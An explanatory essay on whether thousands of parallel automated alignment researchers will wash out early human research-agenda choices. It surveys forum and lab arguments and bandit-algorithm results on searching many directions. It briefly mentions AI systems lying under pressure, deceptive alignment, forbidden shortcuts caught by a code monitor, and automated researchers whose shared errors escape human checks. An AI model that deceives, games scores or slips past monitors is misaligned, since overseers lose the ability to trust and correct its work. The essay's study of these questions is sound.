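# Whether abundant parallel AI research labor makes early human agenda choices matter less

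## What the question is and the ideas it rests on

Alignment research is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to notice when they don't. Until recently, people did nearly all of it themselves, and a small team that pursued one approach had to neglect others. AI agents can now do part of the work, with many copies running in parallel. It is therefore an open question how much people's early choices (which problem to state, which methods to favor, what to count as success) will still shape the field's results.

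Suppose that in late 2026 four people at an AI company want to stop a language model from lying. When a user pressures the model, it makes false statements about things it otherwise gets right. The team could retrain the model on examples of honest answers under pressure, or have a second model cross-examine it. They could also build a detector that reads the model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while producing an answer) and flags patterns that look like lying. They have enough people to do only one of these properly. They choose the detector, partly because one of them wrote a thesis on activations, and over the next months they build software for it and a test set of 2,000 known lies to measure how many the detector catches.

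In late 2028 the same company can assign five thousand copies of an AI model to the problem, and some of them could start on the two neglected approaches the first afternoon. Will the choice made in 2026 still affect which method the company finally uses?

### Alignment research and its agendas

Much alignment research deals with failures about as concrete as this one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked on ten of them, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (harmful requests disguised so that the model doesn't refuse them). Other problems are harder to pin down, such as scalable oversight, the problem of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Nobody has such a system to practice on. The usual reason for wanting AI to do alignment research, which the philosopher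 Joe Carlsmith gives in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is that making very capable AI safe may take a lot of difficult research in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

A research agenda is a problem framing together with a favored family of methods and a view of what would count as success. The four people in the example have an agenda, though they may never have written it down. They assume that lying leaves a trace inside the network, they build detectors to find it, and they will count the work a success if the detector catches nearly all of the 2,000 lies. A research direction is a narrower line of work, such as "use the model's internal activations", and can be part of several agendas. For example, researchers who think the training data causes the lying might also look at activations, to find out which training examples are responsible.

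The difference between choosing a research direction and choosing the framing and measure of success matters a good deal once many copies of an AI agent are available. An agent can switch directions in minutes, but the other two usually come with its instructions.

### Research in parallel copies

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, and a company can run as many instances of it as it has hardware for. Parallel copies are instances of the same model working on research at the same time. An instance that proposes, runs and analyzes alignment experiments with little human input is an automated alignment researcher, or AAR.

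Chen and colleagues' set-up illustrates the routine. Four agents survey the literature on one failure, and then five AARs work on it in parallel. Each AAR reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes up its top choice as a short paper before it has any results. A separate monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts. The AAR then trains a small language model for about half an hour on a single high-end chip, a separate program scores the outcome, and the score goes up on a forum that all five read. The AAR repeats this cycle for up to 48 hours. This is hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a method and keeping the changes that raise a score.

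People still made decisions here, mostly before the agents started. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an earlier study, ran nine copies of a Claude model and gave each a vague hint about where to begin, so that they would not all pursue nearly identical ideas. One hint recommended tools for looking inside the network, and another suggested reweighting the training data. The researchers had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

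Outside such studies the numbers are much larger. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, though this count covers all of the company's AI development, not just alignment work. Researchers at OpenAI often run several agent sessions at once, and people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). It is therefore plausible that a company could run five thousand copies on one problem in 2028, but it is unclear whether one would devote that many to a single alignment problem.

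### What a copy needs besides itself

Experiment compute is the computing power used to run experiments, as distinct from the computing power that runs the AI researchers themselves. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running one AAR at roughly $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour they paid human researchers, but the $4 leaves out the chip on which the AAR trains its test models. Anthropic's nine-copy study counted both the agents and the training and came to about $22 per agent-hour. The studies used different models and experiments, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure what experiments cost, but it does show that a low-cost researcher doesn't guarantee low-cost research. If all five thousand copies in the example started a half-hour training run at the same moment, the company would need five thousand chips, even with small models. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's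 longer piece on the automation of its own work, likewise reports that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute.

When experiments are limited, somebody or something has to divide them up. Exploration means using resources to learn which options are good, and exploitation means using them on the option that looks best now. Suppose the company can afford 300 training runs on the lying problem. It might give 20 runs to each of the three approaches and put the remaining 240 into whichever looks best. But an approach that needs 50 runs of tuning before it works will look like a failure after 20. Giving each approach 60 runs guards against that and leaves only 120 for improving the winner. Extra copies of the researcher don't raise the total of 300, though they may find ways to learn more from each run.

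Research taste is the ability to judge which directions are worth pursuing before the results are in. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also includes knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end, and says people still have better taste than AI. Taste is more valuable when testing a direction uses a larger share of the available runs. A person who can rule out cross-examination in advance saves the company 20 or 60 runs, which is a large share of 300 but a negligible share of 300,000.

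All of this assumes that a run, once finished, gives a readable answer. An outcome-gradable task is a research task whose success can be scored automatically and reliably. Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the available improvement it achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − starting score) / (best possible score − starting score)

If a model resists pressure to lie in 40% of test cases before training and 70% afterwards, and the ceiling is 100%, the method has closed (70 − 40) / (100 − 40), or half, of the gap. Each failure was measured on three to five benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed way of scoring), and the results were combined with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve even one of them. An agent can work overnight to raise a score like this without human input.

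A fuzzy task is a research task without clear evaluation criteria, on which human judgment can be systematically wrong. In the example, counting how many of the 2,000 lies the detector catches is outcome-gradable, but deciding whether those lies resemble the ones a far more capable model would tell in 2028 is fuzzy, and the count would not reveal a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues, citing Bowkis and colleagues (2026), note that an automated researcher can be dangerous on fuzzy tasks because the people checking its work may share its mistakes or miss them.

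Carlsmith divides research slightly differently. He calls research "number-go-up" when the only thing to check is whether a metric improved. He counts most empirical alignment research as normal science, in which people read an experimental result and argue about whether it fits the hypothesis. They have a fairly good record of getting this right, and a much weaker one in conceptual research, where they have little to go on except thinking. Number-go-up research is outcome-gradable, conceptual research is mostly fuzzy, and normal science is in between, because competent people can usually judge it but no program can reliably do so for them.

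### What "matter less" can mean

The phrase covers at least three different things, and people who argue about it are not always arguing about the same one.

"Matter less" can mean that the final result depends less on the early choice. Testing this in the example would require running history twice, once with the detector and once with the retraining approach, and comparing what the company has at the end. If both histories arrive at the same method, the early choice made no difference to the final result. The answer can depend on when the histories are compared. They might agree by 2030 but still be far apart in early 2029, which is the date that matters if the company releases a dangerous model then.

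"Matter less" can also mean that an extra hour of human agenda-setting changes less than it used to. That hour can become more valuable even as the result comes to depend less on the early choice. Suppose the copies try all three approaches in 2028 and the company ends up where it would have ended up anyway, so the 2026 choice made no difference. Suppose also that in the same week one of the four people notices that all three approaches assume the model knows when it is lying, and that the worst cases are those in which it has convinced itself of the falsehood. An hour spent on that thought redirects five thousand copies, whereas in 2026 it would have redirected four people.

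The reverse can happen too. Suppose the copies in 2028 inherit the detector software and the test set, and everything they produce is a detector of some kind. The 2026 choice then affects every result. But if the copies choose among kinds of detector as well as any person could, and nobody is willing to discard the test set, another hour of human thought about research directions adds nothing.

Finally, "matter less" can be a comparison with other human work, meaning that choosing an agenda is worth less than, for example, building evaluations. An hour of choosing directions might be worth ten times what it was in 2026, and an hour of writing better tests a hundred times. An adviser should then tell the four people to spend their week writing tests, even though their judgment about directions would be worth more than ever. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor, in which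 people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. They also report that starting the agents from a human researcher's idea did not raise scores. That result bears on the worth of a starting idea once the benchmark is fixed, but not on the worth of choosing the benchmark.

But a view of what counts as success is part of an agenda, so whoever writes the benchmark has already made a large part of the agenda choice. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, puts designing benchmarks and metrics closer to conceptual research than to running experiments, and thinks it is often the hardest part of empirical alignment work. On that view, the advice to build evaluations instead of choosing agendas is partly advice to choose agendas by building evaluations. The advice actually gives less weight to the choice among methods, which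 in the example is the choice of detector over retraining.

### The two claims

The dispute is mainly over whether the final result will depend on early choices.

The wash-out claim is that early human agenda choices will have little effect on research results once AI labor is abundant. On this view, there will be enough AI copies to try every direction worth trying, including the ones people passed over, and the results will show which directions are good. Anthropic's nine-copy study suggests something similar, that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of taste.

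The selection claim is that early choices keep their influence however many AI copies there are, because compute, evaluation criteria and human attention still select among research directions. A direction can lose because it gets too few experiments, does badly on the measure in use, or produces results that never reach a person with time to act on them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, touches on one part of this when it notes that people still have to decide which metrics are worth maximizing.

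People who make the selection claim often appeal to path dependence, meaning that a later state depends on the order of early events even after the original reasons for those events are gone. In the example, the person with the thesis on activations may have left the company by 2028. The copies still score themselves on the 2,000 lies, because every earlier result used them and nobody wants to lose the comparison. A method that stops the model from lying scores zero on that test set, because it gives the detector nothing to catch.

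## The arguments on each side, as their authors state them

Nobody seems to have written out the wash-out claim in full. Parts of it turn up in company blog posts and forum threads, usually with a step or two missing. Put in order, the parts make an argument with five premises:

1. AI research labor will be cheap and plentiful.
2. The copies will cover the directions, meaning that between them they will pursue every research direction worth pursuing, including those that people passed over.
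3. Each direction will be cheap enough to test.
4. People, or the programs that score results, will recognize the directions that work.
5. There will be time to switch to those directions before anyone makes a decision that is hard to reverse.

If all five premises hold, early choices have little effect on the result. In the lying example, the copies try retraining and cross-examination in 2028, one of these beats the detector, and the company switches to it before releasing a dangerous model. If any premise fails, the 2026 choice can remain in place. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about a third. They probably aren't independent, since plentiful labor may also find cheaper ways to test things, so a third is probably too low. The conclusion is still less certain than any one premise.

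### Volume in place of taste

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes premise 1. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example of how large the labor supply might be. Suppose a coalition trains a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips in existence, then stops making its AI more capable and uses the same chips to run copies. The copies would produce about 20 million tokens (word fragments) a second. If 100 tokens do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's time, the copies would do the work of 200,000 researchers. The 100-token figure is a simplifying assumption, and the calculation leaves no chips for experiments.

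The best-known argument for premise 2 comes from the nine-copy study of April 2026. People often object that AI agents lack research taste, but Anthropic suggests that volume might compensate. Agents that can run many experiments very cheaply could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found directly. They might also succeed in directions that such a researcher would have abandoned. Suppose that one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of an agent's. The agent then needs ten times as many tries to get as many successes. That is no obstacle if a try costs a few dollars, but a serious one if it takes a thousand chips for a week.

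Wen, Qiu and colleagues go further in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the same study. If taste means only picking directions that turn out well, regardless of qualities like elegance, they think it debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. They give the example of a method that estimates how likely each training label is to be correct, which sounds elegant but might do worse in practice than simple self-distillation (training a model on its own outputs). The agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen, Qiu and colleagues report having expected to fail. They write that thousands of AARs working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours.

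Both suggestions come with caveats. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, and says most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. The copies explored different directions partly because people had given them different starting points, so the study is weak evidence that copies would do so on their own.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of the technical report, made a similar proposal a few months earlier in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). If taste proves hard to automate, he suggests letting the models try lots of things, including ones that better taste would rule out, and then filtering the findings. The models could also replicate the most interesting results many times. He adds that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. That is probably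 true, but it is weak evidence about how much those decisions matter. The four people in the example may have spent only a week choosing the detector and months building it, but their choice still determined what those months of work produced.

*Takes on automating alignment*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, is enthusiastic about agents and encourages researchers to recast alignment tasks so that agents can hill-climb on them. For instance, an agent could improve a method of filtering training data by raising a score for how much misalignment the filter removes per data point discarded. But the writer also guesses, in passing, that people could have beaten Anthropic's agents if they had run as many experiments. If so, the agents won by running more experiments, as Anthropic suggests, while the people learned more from each one. The agents' advantage would then shrink wherever experiments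 are scarce, which is where premise 3 fails.

*You can't skip exploration* separates these effects by treating research output as dependent on throughput (how many experiments one runs), modelling efficiency (how much general insight one gets from each) and exploration quality (how well one chooses them). Extra copies raise throughput directly, while taste governs exploration quality. On this account, Anthropic's suggestion is a bet that throughput can substitute for exploration quality at an affordable price.

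### A year of progress in a day

The blog post *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* makes the strongest version of the wash-out claim. Its writer argues that if automated researchers make the future research loop much more powerful than today's, current progress on alignment methods hardly matters, because the future loop will reproduce a year of it in a day. In the lying example, the detector would be two years ahead of retraining by late 2028, and copies working on retraining could close that gap in two days.

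A 365-fold speed-up needs more than plentiful labor, however. Doing a year's experiments in a day takes 365 times the chips, unless the copies find ways to learn the same things from fewer runs. Some steps also have to happen in sequence. The worked example of 20 million tokens a second assumes that each copy produces about 50 tokens a second. If a human researcher's thinking is equivalent to 100 tokens a second, that is 400,000 copies each working at half a person's speed. They could explore many approaches at once, but each copy would take longer than a person to work through a long chain of reasoning. Newer models may be faster, and the argument depends on how much faster.

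The writer exempts benchmark creation from the year-in-a-day argument, which is a large exception, because creating benchmarks seems to require deep understanding and philosophizing that may not be easy to automate. For example, deciding whether an AI system solved coding problems without cheating is close to the alignment problem itself. Researchers can plant vulnerabilities and see whether the system exploits them, but catching superhuman cheating would take superhumanly complex and realistic traps. The writer therefore expects people to need help from trustworthy AI systems, and wants a process that keeps producing new benchmarks, since no fixed one will work for all future systems.

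On this view, the choice of what counts as success has a lasting effect, unlike the choice of methods. The writer thinks current research on methods also matters, though less, because it can teach people unexpected things about how to evaluate alignment.

### Recognizing a winner in time

Premise 4 is easiest to defend where a measure already exists. Leike lists several such areas. To measure how aligned a company's released models are, for example, one AI agent tries to provoke bad behavior from the model and a second model judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. In other areas he would write a rubric, let the agents optimize against it, and refine it until it was hard to game. But he says his colleagues spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress, and he counts automated alignment research among them.

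A commenter under Leike's post saw a more basic problem: human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Leike agreed that this was worth worrying about, but he expected people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, which would let them use prompts to work around the shared errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar concern about fuzzy tasks. Shared errors are a particular problem for the wash-out claim, because replicating a finding many times, as Leike proposes, does little good if every replication has the same flaw.

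Carlsmith sees a way to make premise 4 truer over time. Automated researchers could start with empirical work and use a huge amount of effort there to test and improve evaluation methods, which would then help people judge conceptual research. An early human choice still matters on this path, since somebody has to assign the automated researchers to evaluation first.

Few writers on the wash-out side defend premise 5. Carlsmith lists too little time, compute, money and staff among the ways to fail even with AI that matches top human experts at alignment research. He calls these practical failures extremely serious and offers no clever answer beyond putting in the work and restraining the development of more capable AI. Leike also warns that automating AI research might improve capabilities so fast that little time remains. Premise 5 therefore depends mostly on how fast companies choose to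 go, and better automated researchers may make it less likely to hold because they can also speed up capabilities.

### Nesov's case for unfinished agendas

Nesov (2025) makes the most direct opposing argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. People who expect very capable AI within a few years often conclude that research needing decades is pointless. Nesov concludes nearly the opposite because of premise 1.

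Nesov first argues that AI researchers can take over only legible research directions, those somebody has described well enough to hand off, and that any research done now changes which directions those are. Even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can go into a prompt that tells a future AI what to work on. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. How far AI can advance a line of research, and how well anyone chooses between lines, depends on how well people already understand them. He concludes that people should get as far as possible in the years or months that remain, even on problems that human effort alone would not make practical for decades. He has in mind agent foundations and decision theory, which study in the abstract what it is to have goals and act on them. He contrasts them with interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) and AI control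 (getting safe work out of AI that may be untrustworthy), which could plausibly produce useful results soon.

In the lying example, suppose that one of the four people had spent a month of 2026 writing ten muddled pages on what it would mean for a model to convince itself of its own lie. The copies in 2028 could start from those pages. Without them, the line of work would exist only if a copy came up with it and judged it worth the compute. Under the wash-out claim, that is nearly certain once there are enough copies, but Nesov doesn't think so.

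He also says path dependence ends once AIs are superintelligent and reflectively stable, meaning that they would keep their goals after examining them. Until then, while people still control the AIs or roughly aligned AIs are trying to help, the state of research culture shapes the outcome. This is a serious problem for premise 5. The wash-out claim requires the histories to converge before the hard-to-reverse decisions, but in Nesov's account path dependence ends only after a superintelligent AI with settled goals has been built, which is about as hard to reverse as a decision can be.

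In the thread's replies, a commenter called Mis-Understandings narrowed the argument without rejecting it. They pointed out that Nesov assumes the approaches that are fruitful for people are also fruitful for AI. Research on hiding things from AI, for instance, is useful to people but a poor thing to hand over to AI. The same commenter thought the most valuable things to prepare were a framework for verifying an approach and evidence on whether it will ultimately work, which amounts to preparing premise 4 in advance. Another commenter, Haiku, rejected the whole plan because the AI meant to take over the research would itself be misaligned.

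### Who chooses what the copies work on

Nikola Jurkovic, whose reply to Nesov drew the most votes, wrote that agents will pursue a research direction only if a lab's leaders choose it, or if AI agents to which those leaders defer choose it. He argued that a long-term bet the leaders don't respect is unlikely to get any agents, so the work on it will probably be wasted. He therefore advised researchers to put much of their effort into credibility and a widely agreed account of how their work would help. He also advised them to prepare to oversee agents and to postpone engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. He allowed that agents might see the value of an unpopular direction themselves and persuade the leaders, or might not need to ask them.

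John Wentworth thought Jurkovic had misidentified the decision-makers. He argued that no lab has a lasting advantage and that labs don't keep their best models private for long. As long as one lab keeps selling access, outsiders can use models nearly as good as the best to pursue their own agendas, whatever lab leaders think. He concluded that researchers should learn to use AI researchers productively themselves.

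Lucas Teixeira answered that the labs have an advantage in compute. Once AI can automate research, he expected them to shift much of that compute to their own projects, leaving research outside industry unable to compete. He added that finishing sooner than before would not help if other people finished a catastrophic AI even sooner. Wentworth doubted both that every lab would stop selling access and that compute would limit alignment research at all. Thane Ruthenis then described how access might narrow without any lab deciding to hoard chips. Past some level of capability, public access might bring lawsuits over cyberattacks, or a lab might earn more by using its models to start its own businesses. A lab might also sell only to large, vetted customers. Ruthenis noted that if progress speeds up, a 90-day lag could be as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

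Wentworth comes closest to the view that early agenda choices will matter less, because he expects abundant AI labor to reach neglected agendas. But he expects this to happen through people who already care about those agendas and have learned to direct the models. If he is right, lab leaders have less control over which agendas survive, and the early choices of many people outside the labs have more influence.

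### Bad seeds

Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, disputed the value of Nesov's seeds. He conceded that an unfinished decision-theory paper would probably help a later AI researcher somewhat, but he thought short timelines made such long-horizon work about ten times less useful. He offered no calculation for that figure. He also argued that deep theory takes time away from governance and the safety of existing systems. He suspected motivated reasoning, since Nesov's argument gives theorists a reason to continue their existing work.

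Charbel-Raphaël also objects that a seed might do harm. If present work on agent foundations points the wrong way, passing it on could entrench bad ideas, and future AI might be better off with less guidance of higher quality, perhaps about methodology or verification. This objection to Nesov does not support the view that early choices wash out. Copies that reliably recognized good directions would drop a bad seed within days and lose almost nothing, so anyone who fears entrenchment expects the early choice to persist. Nesov and Charbel-Raphaël therefore agree that seeds have lasting effects but disagree about whether to plant these ones.

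### Cheap execution and the price of judgment

David Africa, whose team does alignment research and advises on funding it, turns premise 1 against the conclusion in a different way. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts research tasks into four categories:

- A is specified execution, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model. He expects near-full automation within 6 to 12 months.
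- B is open-ended technical work within a domain, such as designing a new test for sycophancy.
- C is formalization, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question. An example is defining deceptive alignment (an AI's pretending to share its developers' goals) tightly enough to test for it. AI might roughly double a researcher's output here, with no step change within 18 months.
- D is strategic judgment about what the field should work on, which he suspects will be the last to go.

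He thinks the main bottleneck is in C. Three of the five research agendas he considers explicitly state that the right precise questions haven't been found. An AI can propose twenty formalizations, but a person still has to judge which one captures the concern. So as execution gets easier, people with good judgment about directions become much more valuable, and he would stop funding implementation capacity and invest heavily in them.

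He says himself that the evidence is uneven. For A he can point to benchmarks and reports from the labs. For C he calls the quantitative evidence thin and asks readers to tell him of a good benchmark, and for D he relies mostly on what nobody has yet claimed. He also describes ways he could be wrong. A breakthrough in checking alignment claims could move formalization toward B, and copies might be able to acquire taste by search, much as Anthropic suggests.

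Africa argues that an hour of human judgment becomes more valuable, which is the opposite of "matter less" in the second sense. Even if he is right, the selection claim doesn't follow, because his argument doesn't show that early hours of judgment have lasting effects. A person with excellent judgment in 2028 could look at five thousand copies building detectors and throw the detectors out.

Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) compares two ways that human and AI work could combine. In an additive model, they add up toward a fixed amount of work that alignment requires. In a multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so their understanding multiplies its output. Suppose people contribute 2 units and AI contributes 100. One more human unit raises the additive total from 102 to 103 and the multiplicative total from 200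 to 300. Understanding takes time to acquire, so what people study early affects which AI research they can use later. This is a possible reason for early choices to persist even though nobody is forced to keep them.

Commenters on that post disputed the link. One expected the shortage of human supervisors to end fairly soon, and thought it more urgent to develop oversight methods that would let people use more powerful models safely. Another agreed that AI multiplies competence but warned that some competence is negative, so a researcher with a mistaken agenda might go wrong faster.

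### Which premise each critic denies

All of this is argument, not measurement. Anthropic's suggestion has one experiment behind it, on a problem chosen to suit automation, while Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten and Africa's 18 months are personal estimates. The critics also aim at different premises, so evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched:

- Nesov denies premise 2, because copies without human agendas must fall back on the AI's own judgment, and his point about path dependence counts against premise 5.
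- Jurkovic denies premise 2, because agents cover only the directions that lab leaders, or the AIs they trust, select.
- Teixeira denies premise 3 for anyone outside the labs, and doubts premise 5 because dangerous AI may arrive first.
- Ruthenis doubts premise 1 for outsiders, who may lose access to the best models.
- Wentworth defends premise 3, but accepts premise 2 only where people with neglected agendas direct the models.
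- Charbel-Raphaël denies none of the five outright, though his fear of entrenchment makes sense only if premise 4 sometimes fails.
- Africa denies premise 4 for formalization and strategy, at least until about September 2027.
- Gietelink Oldenziel makes premise 4 depend on how well people understand the research they are judging.
- The writer of *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* accepts the conclusion for methods but not for benchmarks, without which premise 4 has nothing to rest on.

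## Mathematical models of searching many directions at once

Some premises of the wash-out argument, such as that each direction will take little enough effort to test, are partly mathematical. In the basic problem, a team has a list of options of unknown quality and a limited number of noisy tests, and wants to find the best option or one close to it. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied this problem for almost a century, often with drug trials in mind and more recently web advertising. Their results show how much extra parallel workers help under exact assumptions, which alignment research may or may not meet.

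### Arms, pulls and a fixed budget

The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces a row of these machines, which pay out at different rates that the gambler doesn't know. Each machine is an arm and each play is a pull. In the lying example, an arm would be a research direction, a pull a training run, and the payout the run's score.

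The gambler wants to lose as little as possible while learning which machine is best. Cumulative regret measures that loss as the total payout the gambler misses by not playing the best machine from the start. Doctors comparing two drugs have the same concern, because every patient who gets the worse drug loses out. A research team usually cares more about how good its final method is, since a run on a poor method wastes only that run. Finding the best option under these conditions is called best-arm identification. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, warn that a strategy that does well on cumulative payoff won't necessarily do well at this task.

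A team with a fixed budget, like the company with 300 training runs for its lying problem, has a set number of pulls and tries to maximize its chance of choosing correctly. With fixed confidence, the team instead keeps testing until it is, for example, 95% sure of its choice. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) treats fixed confidence as a question of when to stop and fixed budget as a question of how to divide resources.

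The number of pulls a team needs depends mostly on how close the arms' success rates are. If one method succeeds in 60% of runs and another in 50%, ten runs of each will identify the better one only about two times in three. A hundred runs of each raise that to about 92%. The usual measure of difficulty, H, adds up 1/gap² over all the inferior arms, where the gap is the difference between an arm's success rate and the best arm's. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) describes H as roughly the number of pulls needed to find the best arm with reasonable probability. With 40 directions, one succeeding 60% of the time and the rest 50%, H = 39 / 0.1² = 3,900. If the rest succeed only 20% of the time, H = 39 / 0.4², or about 244. Finding a breakthrough therefore takes far fewer pulls than finding a slight improvement.

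### Halving the field

Dividing the pulls equally among all the arms wastes many of them on arms that are plainly bad. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied this problem, and their remedy goes by the name of sequential halving or successive halving. The number of rounds is the number of times one has to halve the list to get down to a single arm, and each round gets an equal share of the budget. A round has three steps:

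1. Divide the round's pulls equally among the arms still in contention.
2. Rank those arms by their average score.
3. Drop the worse half.

A lab with 240 training runs can narrow eight directions to one in three rounds of 80 runs, dropping the worse half each time. In the first round, each direction gets 10 runs. The remaining four get 20 runs each, and the last two get 40 each. Each finalist ends up with 70 runs, compared with 30 if the lab had divided the runs equally. The best direction is dropped in the first round only if at least four of the seven weaker directions outscore it.

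The saving grows with the number of arms. Jamieson and Talwalkar calculated budgets that guarantee halving and equal division will find the best arm. Suppose there are 1,024 arms, and it takes 1,000 pulls of each to tell the best from its closest rival but only 5 to tell it from any other arm. Equal division then needs 1,000 pulls of every arm, or about a million in total, while halving is guaranteed to need only about 123,000. When Jamieson and Talwalkar used halving to tune machine-learning models, it typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than the standard methods they compared it with.

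Halving also has a serious weakness. In this setting, a pull is some additional training, and each arm's score drifts toward a final value at an unknown speed. Suppose the detector will end at 80 points and the retraining approach at 90. A comparison is safe once both scores are within 5 points of their final values. But a team that doesn't know how fast the scores settle can never rule out that a poor-looking arm is the best one. Halving still finds the best arm if the budget is large enough, but the team can't calculate how large that is. Halving is most likely to drop directions that start slowly and finish well.

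### A few rounds of feedback are enough

If the company starts 80 runs at once, it can't use the results of any run to improve the others. The loss compared with running them one after another and adjusting each time is small if the team gets even a few rounds of feedback.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, studied clinical trials, in which doctors treat patients in groups and see each group's results before they design the next. There are two drugs, T patients and M batches. Their policy gives both drugs equally often within a batch, then checks whether one is clearly better. If so, every later patient gets that drug. If the last batch arrives with no clear winner, everyone in it gets the drug with the higher average so far. In the worst case, regret grows as

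T^(1 / (2 − 2^(1−M)))

times a small logarithmic factor. The table gives the bounds and their values for 10,000 patients, leaving out constant factors, so only the relative sizes mean anything.

| Batches | Worst-case regret | At T = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 464 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) × (log T)^(1/7) | 265 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) × (log T)^(1/5) | 212 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) × (log T)^(7/31) | 192 |
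| Feedback after every patient | T^(1/2) | 100 |

Most of the gain comes from the third batch. Perchet and colleagues also proved that no policy with M batches can beat the T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))) rate by more than a constant factor. Their upper bound is proved only for very large trials (more than 13 billion patients, even with two batches), so the figures for 10,000 patients illustrate the pattern but are not guaranteed. Their simulations cover more realistic sizes. With normally distributed outcomes and between 10,000 and 40,000 patients, their policy with 5 batches did better than UCB2, a standard adaptive algorithm that used about 50. UCB2 generally had lower regret in the other comparisons, but it used many more batches, which makes a study much longer when each batch takes months. For a study that checks patients six months after treatment, Perchet and colleagues estimate a duration of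 1.5 years with their batch sizes and as many as 28 years with UCB2.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) extends the result from two arms to any number. The number of batches that gives near-optimal worst-case regret grows very slowly, as log log T. Matching the best regret for each particular set of gaps takes more, on the order of log T.

These two papers measure cumulative regret, whereas a research team mostly cares about its final choice. *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for that goal. The task is to find the most biased of n coins by tossing them. The algorithm tosses every coin, keeps a fraction of them, and keeps a smaller fraction in each later round, because with fewer coins left it can toss each one more often. It needs log* n rounds, where log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm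 of n to bring it down to 1. For 65,536 coins that is 4 rounds, whereas halving the pile each round would take 16. For any realistic number of coins, five rounds are enough to reach the optimal worst-case number of tosses, up to a constant factor. With only one round, the required number of tosses rises by a factor of about log n. The algorithm must be given in advance a lower bound on the gap between the best coin and the next, which a research team rarely knows.

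Halving itself also survives batching. Koyamada, Nishimori and Ishii (2024), in *A Batch Sequential Halving Algorithm without Performance Degradation*, wrote a version that works in batches of fixed size and proved that it picks exactly the same arm as one-at-a-time halving with the same total number of pulls. The condition is that the number of batches is at least

max(4, n/b) × ⌈log₂ n⌉

where n is the number of arms, b the batch size, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 32 arms and 100,000 pulls, 20 batches of 5,000 are enough. Making the batches larger doesn't raise the minimum above 4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉.

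The total number of pulls stays the same in this equivalence, and batching never lowers the number a team needs in any of these models. Five thousand copies could still reduce waiting time. If the company has enough experiment compute for 240 runs, a team using halving can finish them in three rounds, but it gets no extra runs.

The copies also have to share what they learn. Hillel and colleagues studied k players who pull arms separately and can communicate only in rounds. If the players never communicate, they finish no sooner than one player would. A simple majority vote at the end doesn't help, because it works only if each player has already solved the problem. With one well-designed exchange of results, the group finds the best arm √k times faster than a single player, up to logarithmic factors, which is essentially the best possible with one exchange. With 100 copies and 40 directions,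 their method gives each copy a random 24 of the directions. Each copy spends half its pulls finding a favorite and the other half measuring that favorite carefully. Each copy needs about a tenth of the pulls a lone researcher would need, so the group as a whole uses about ten times as many as the lone researcher.

When k copies exchange results several times, the speed-up approaches k, apart from logarithmic factors. This result from Hillel and colleagues is a reason to value shared leaderboards like the one in Chen and colleagues' study. Where experiment compute is scarce, copies that don't share results may do worse than a single copy with the same total compute.

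### When the budget doesn't reach every direction

The bandit results assume enough pulls to try every arm, which is often doubtful. Suppose the company has 40 directions for the lying problem, and exactly one of them works. It has 1,000 units of experiment compute, and a test that reveals whether a direction works takes 100 units, so it can test ten directions. If it picks them at random, it has a 10/40, or 25%, chance of finding the one that works, regardless of how many copies it runs.

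| Cost of a test | Directions tested | Chance of finding the good one by random choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 40 | 100% |
| 20 | 40, with 200 units left over | 100% |

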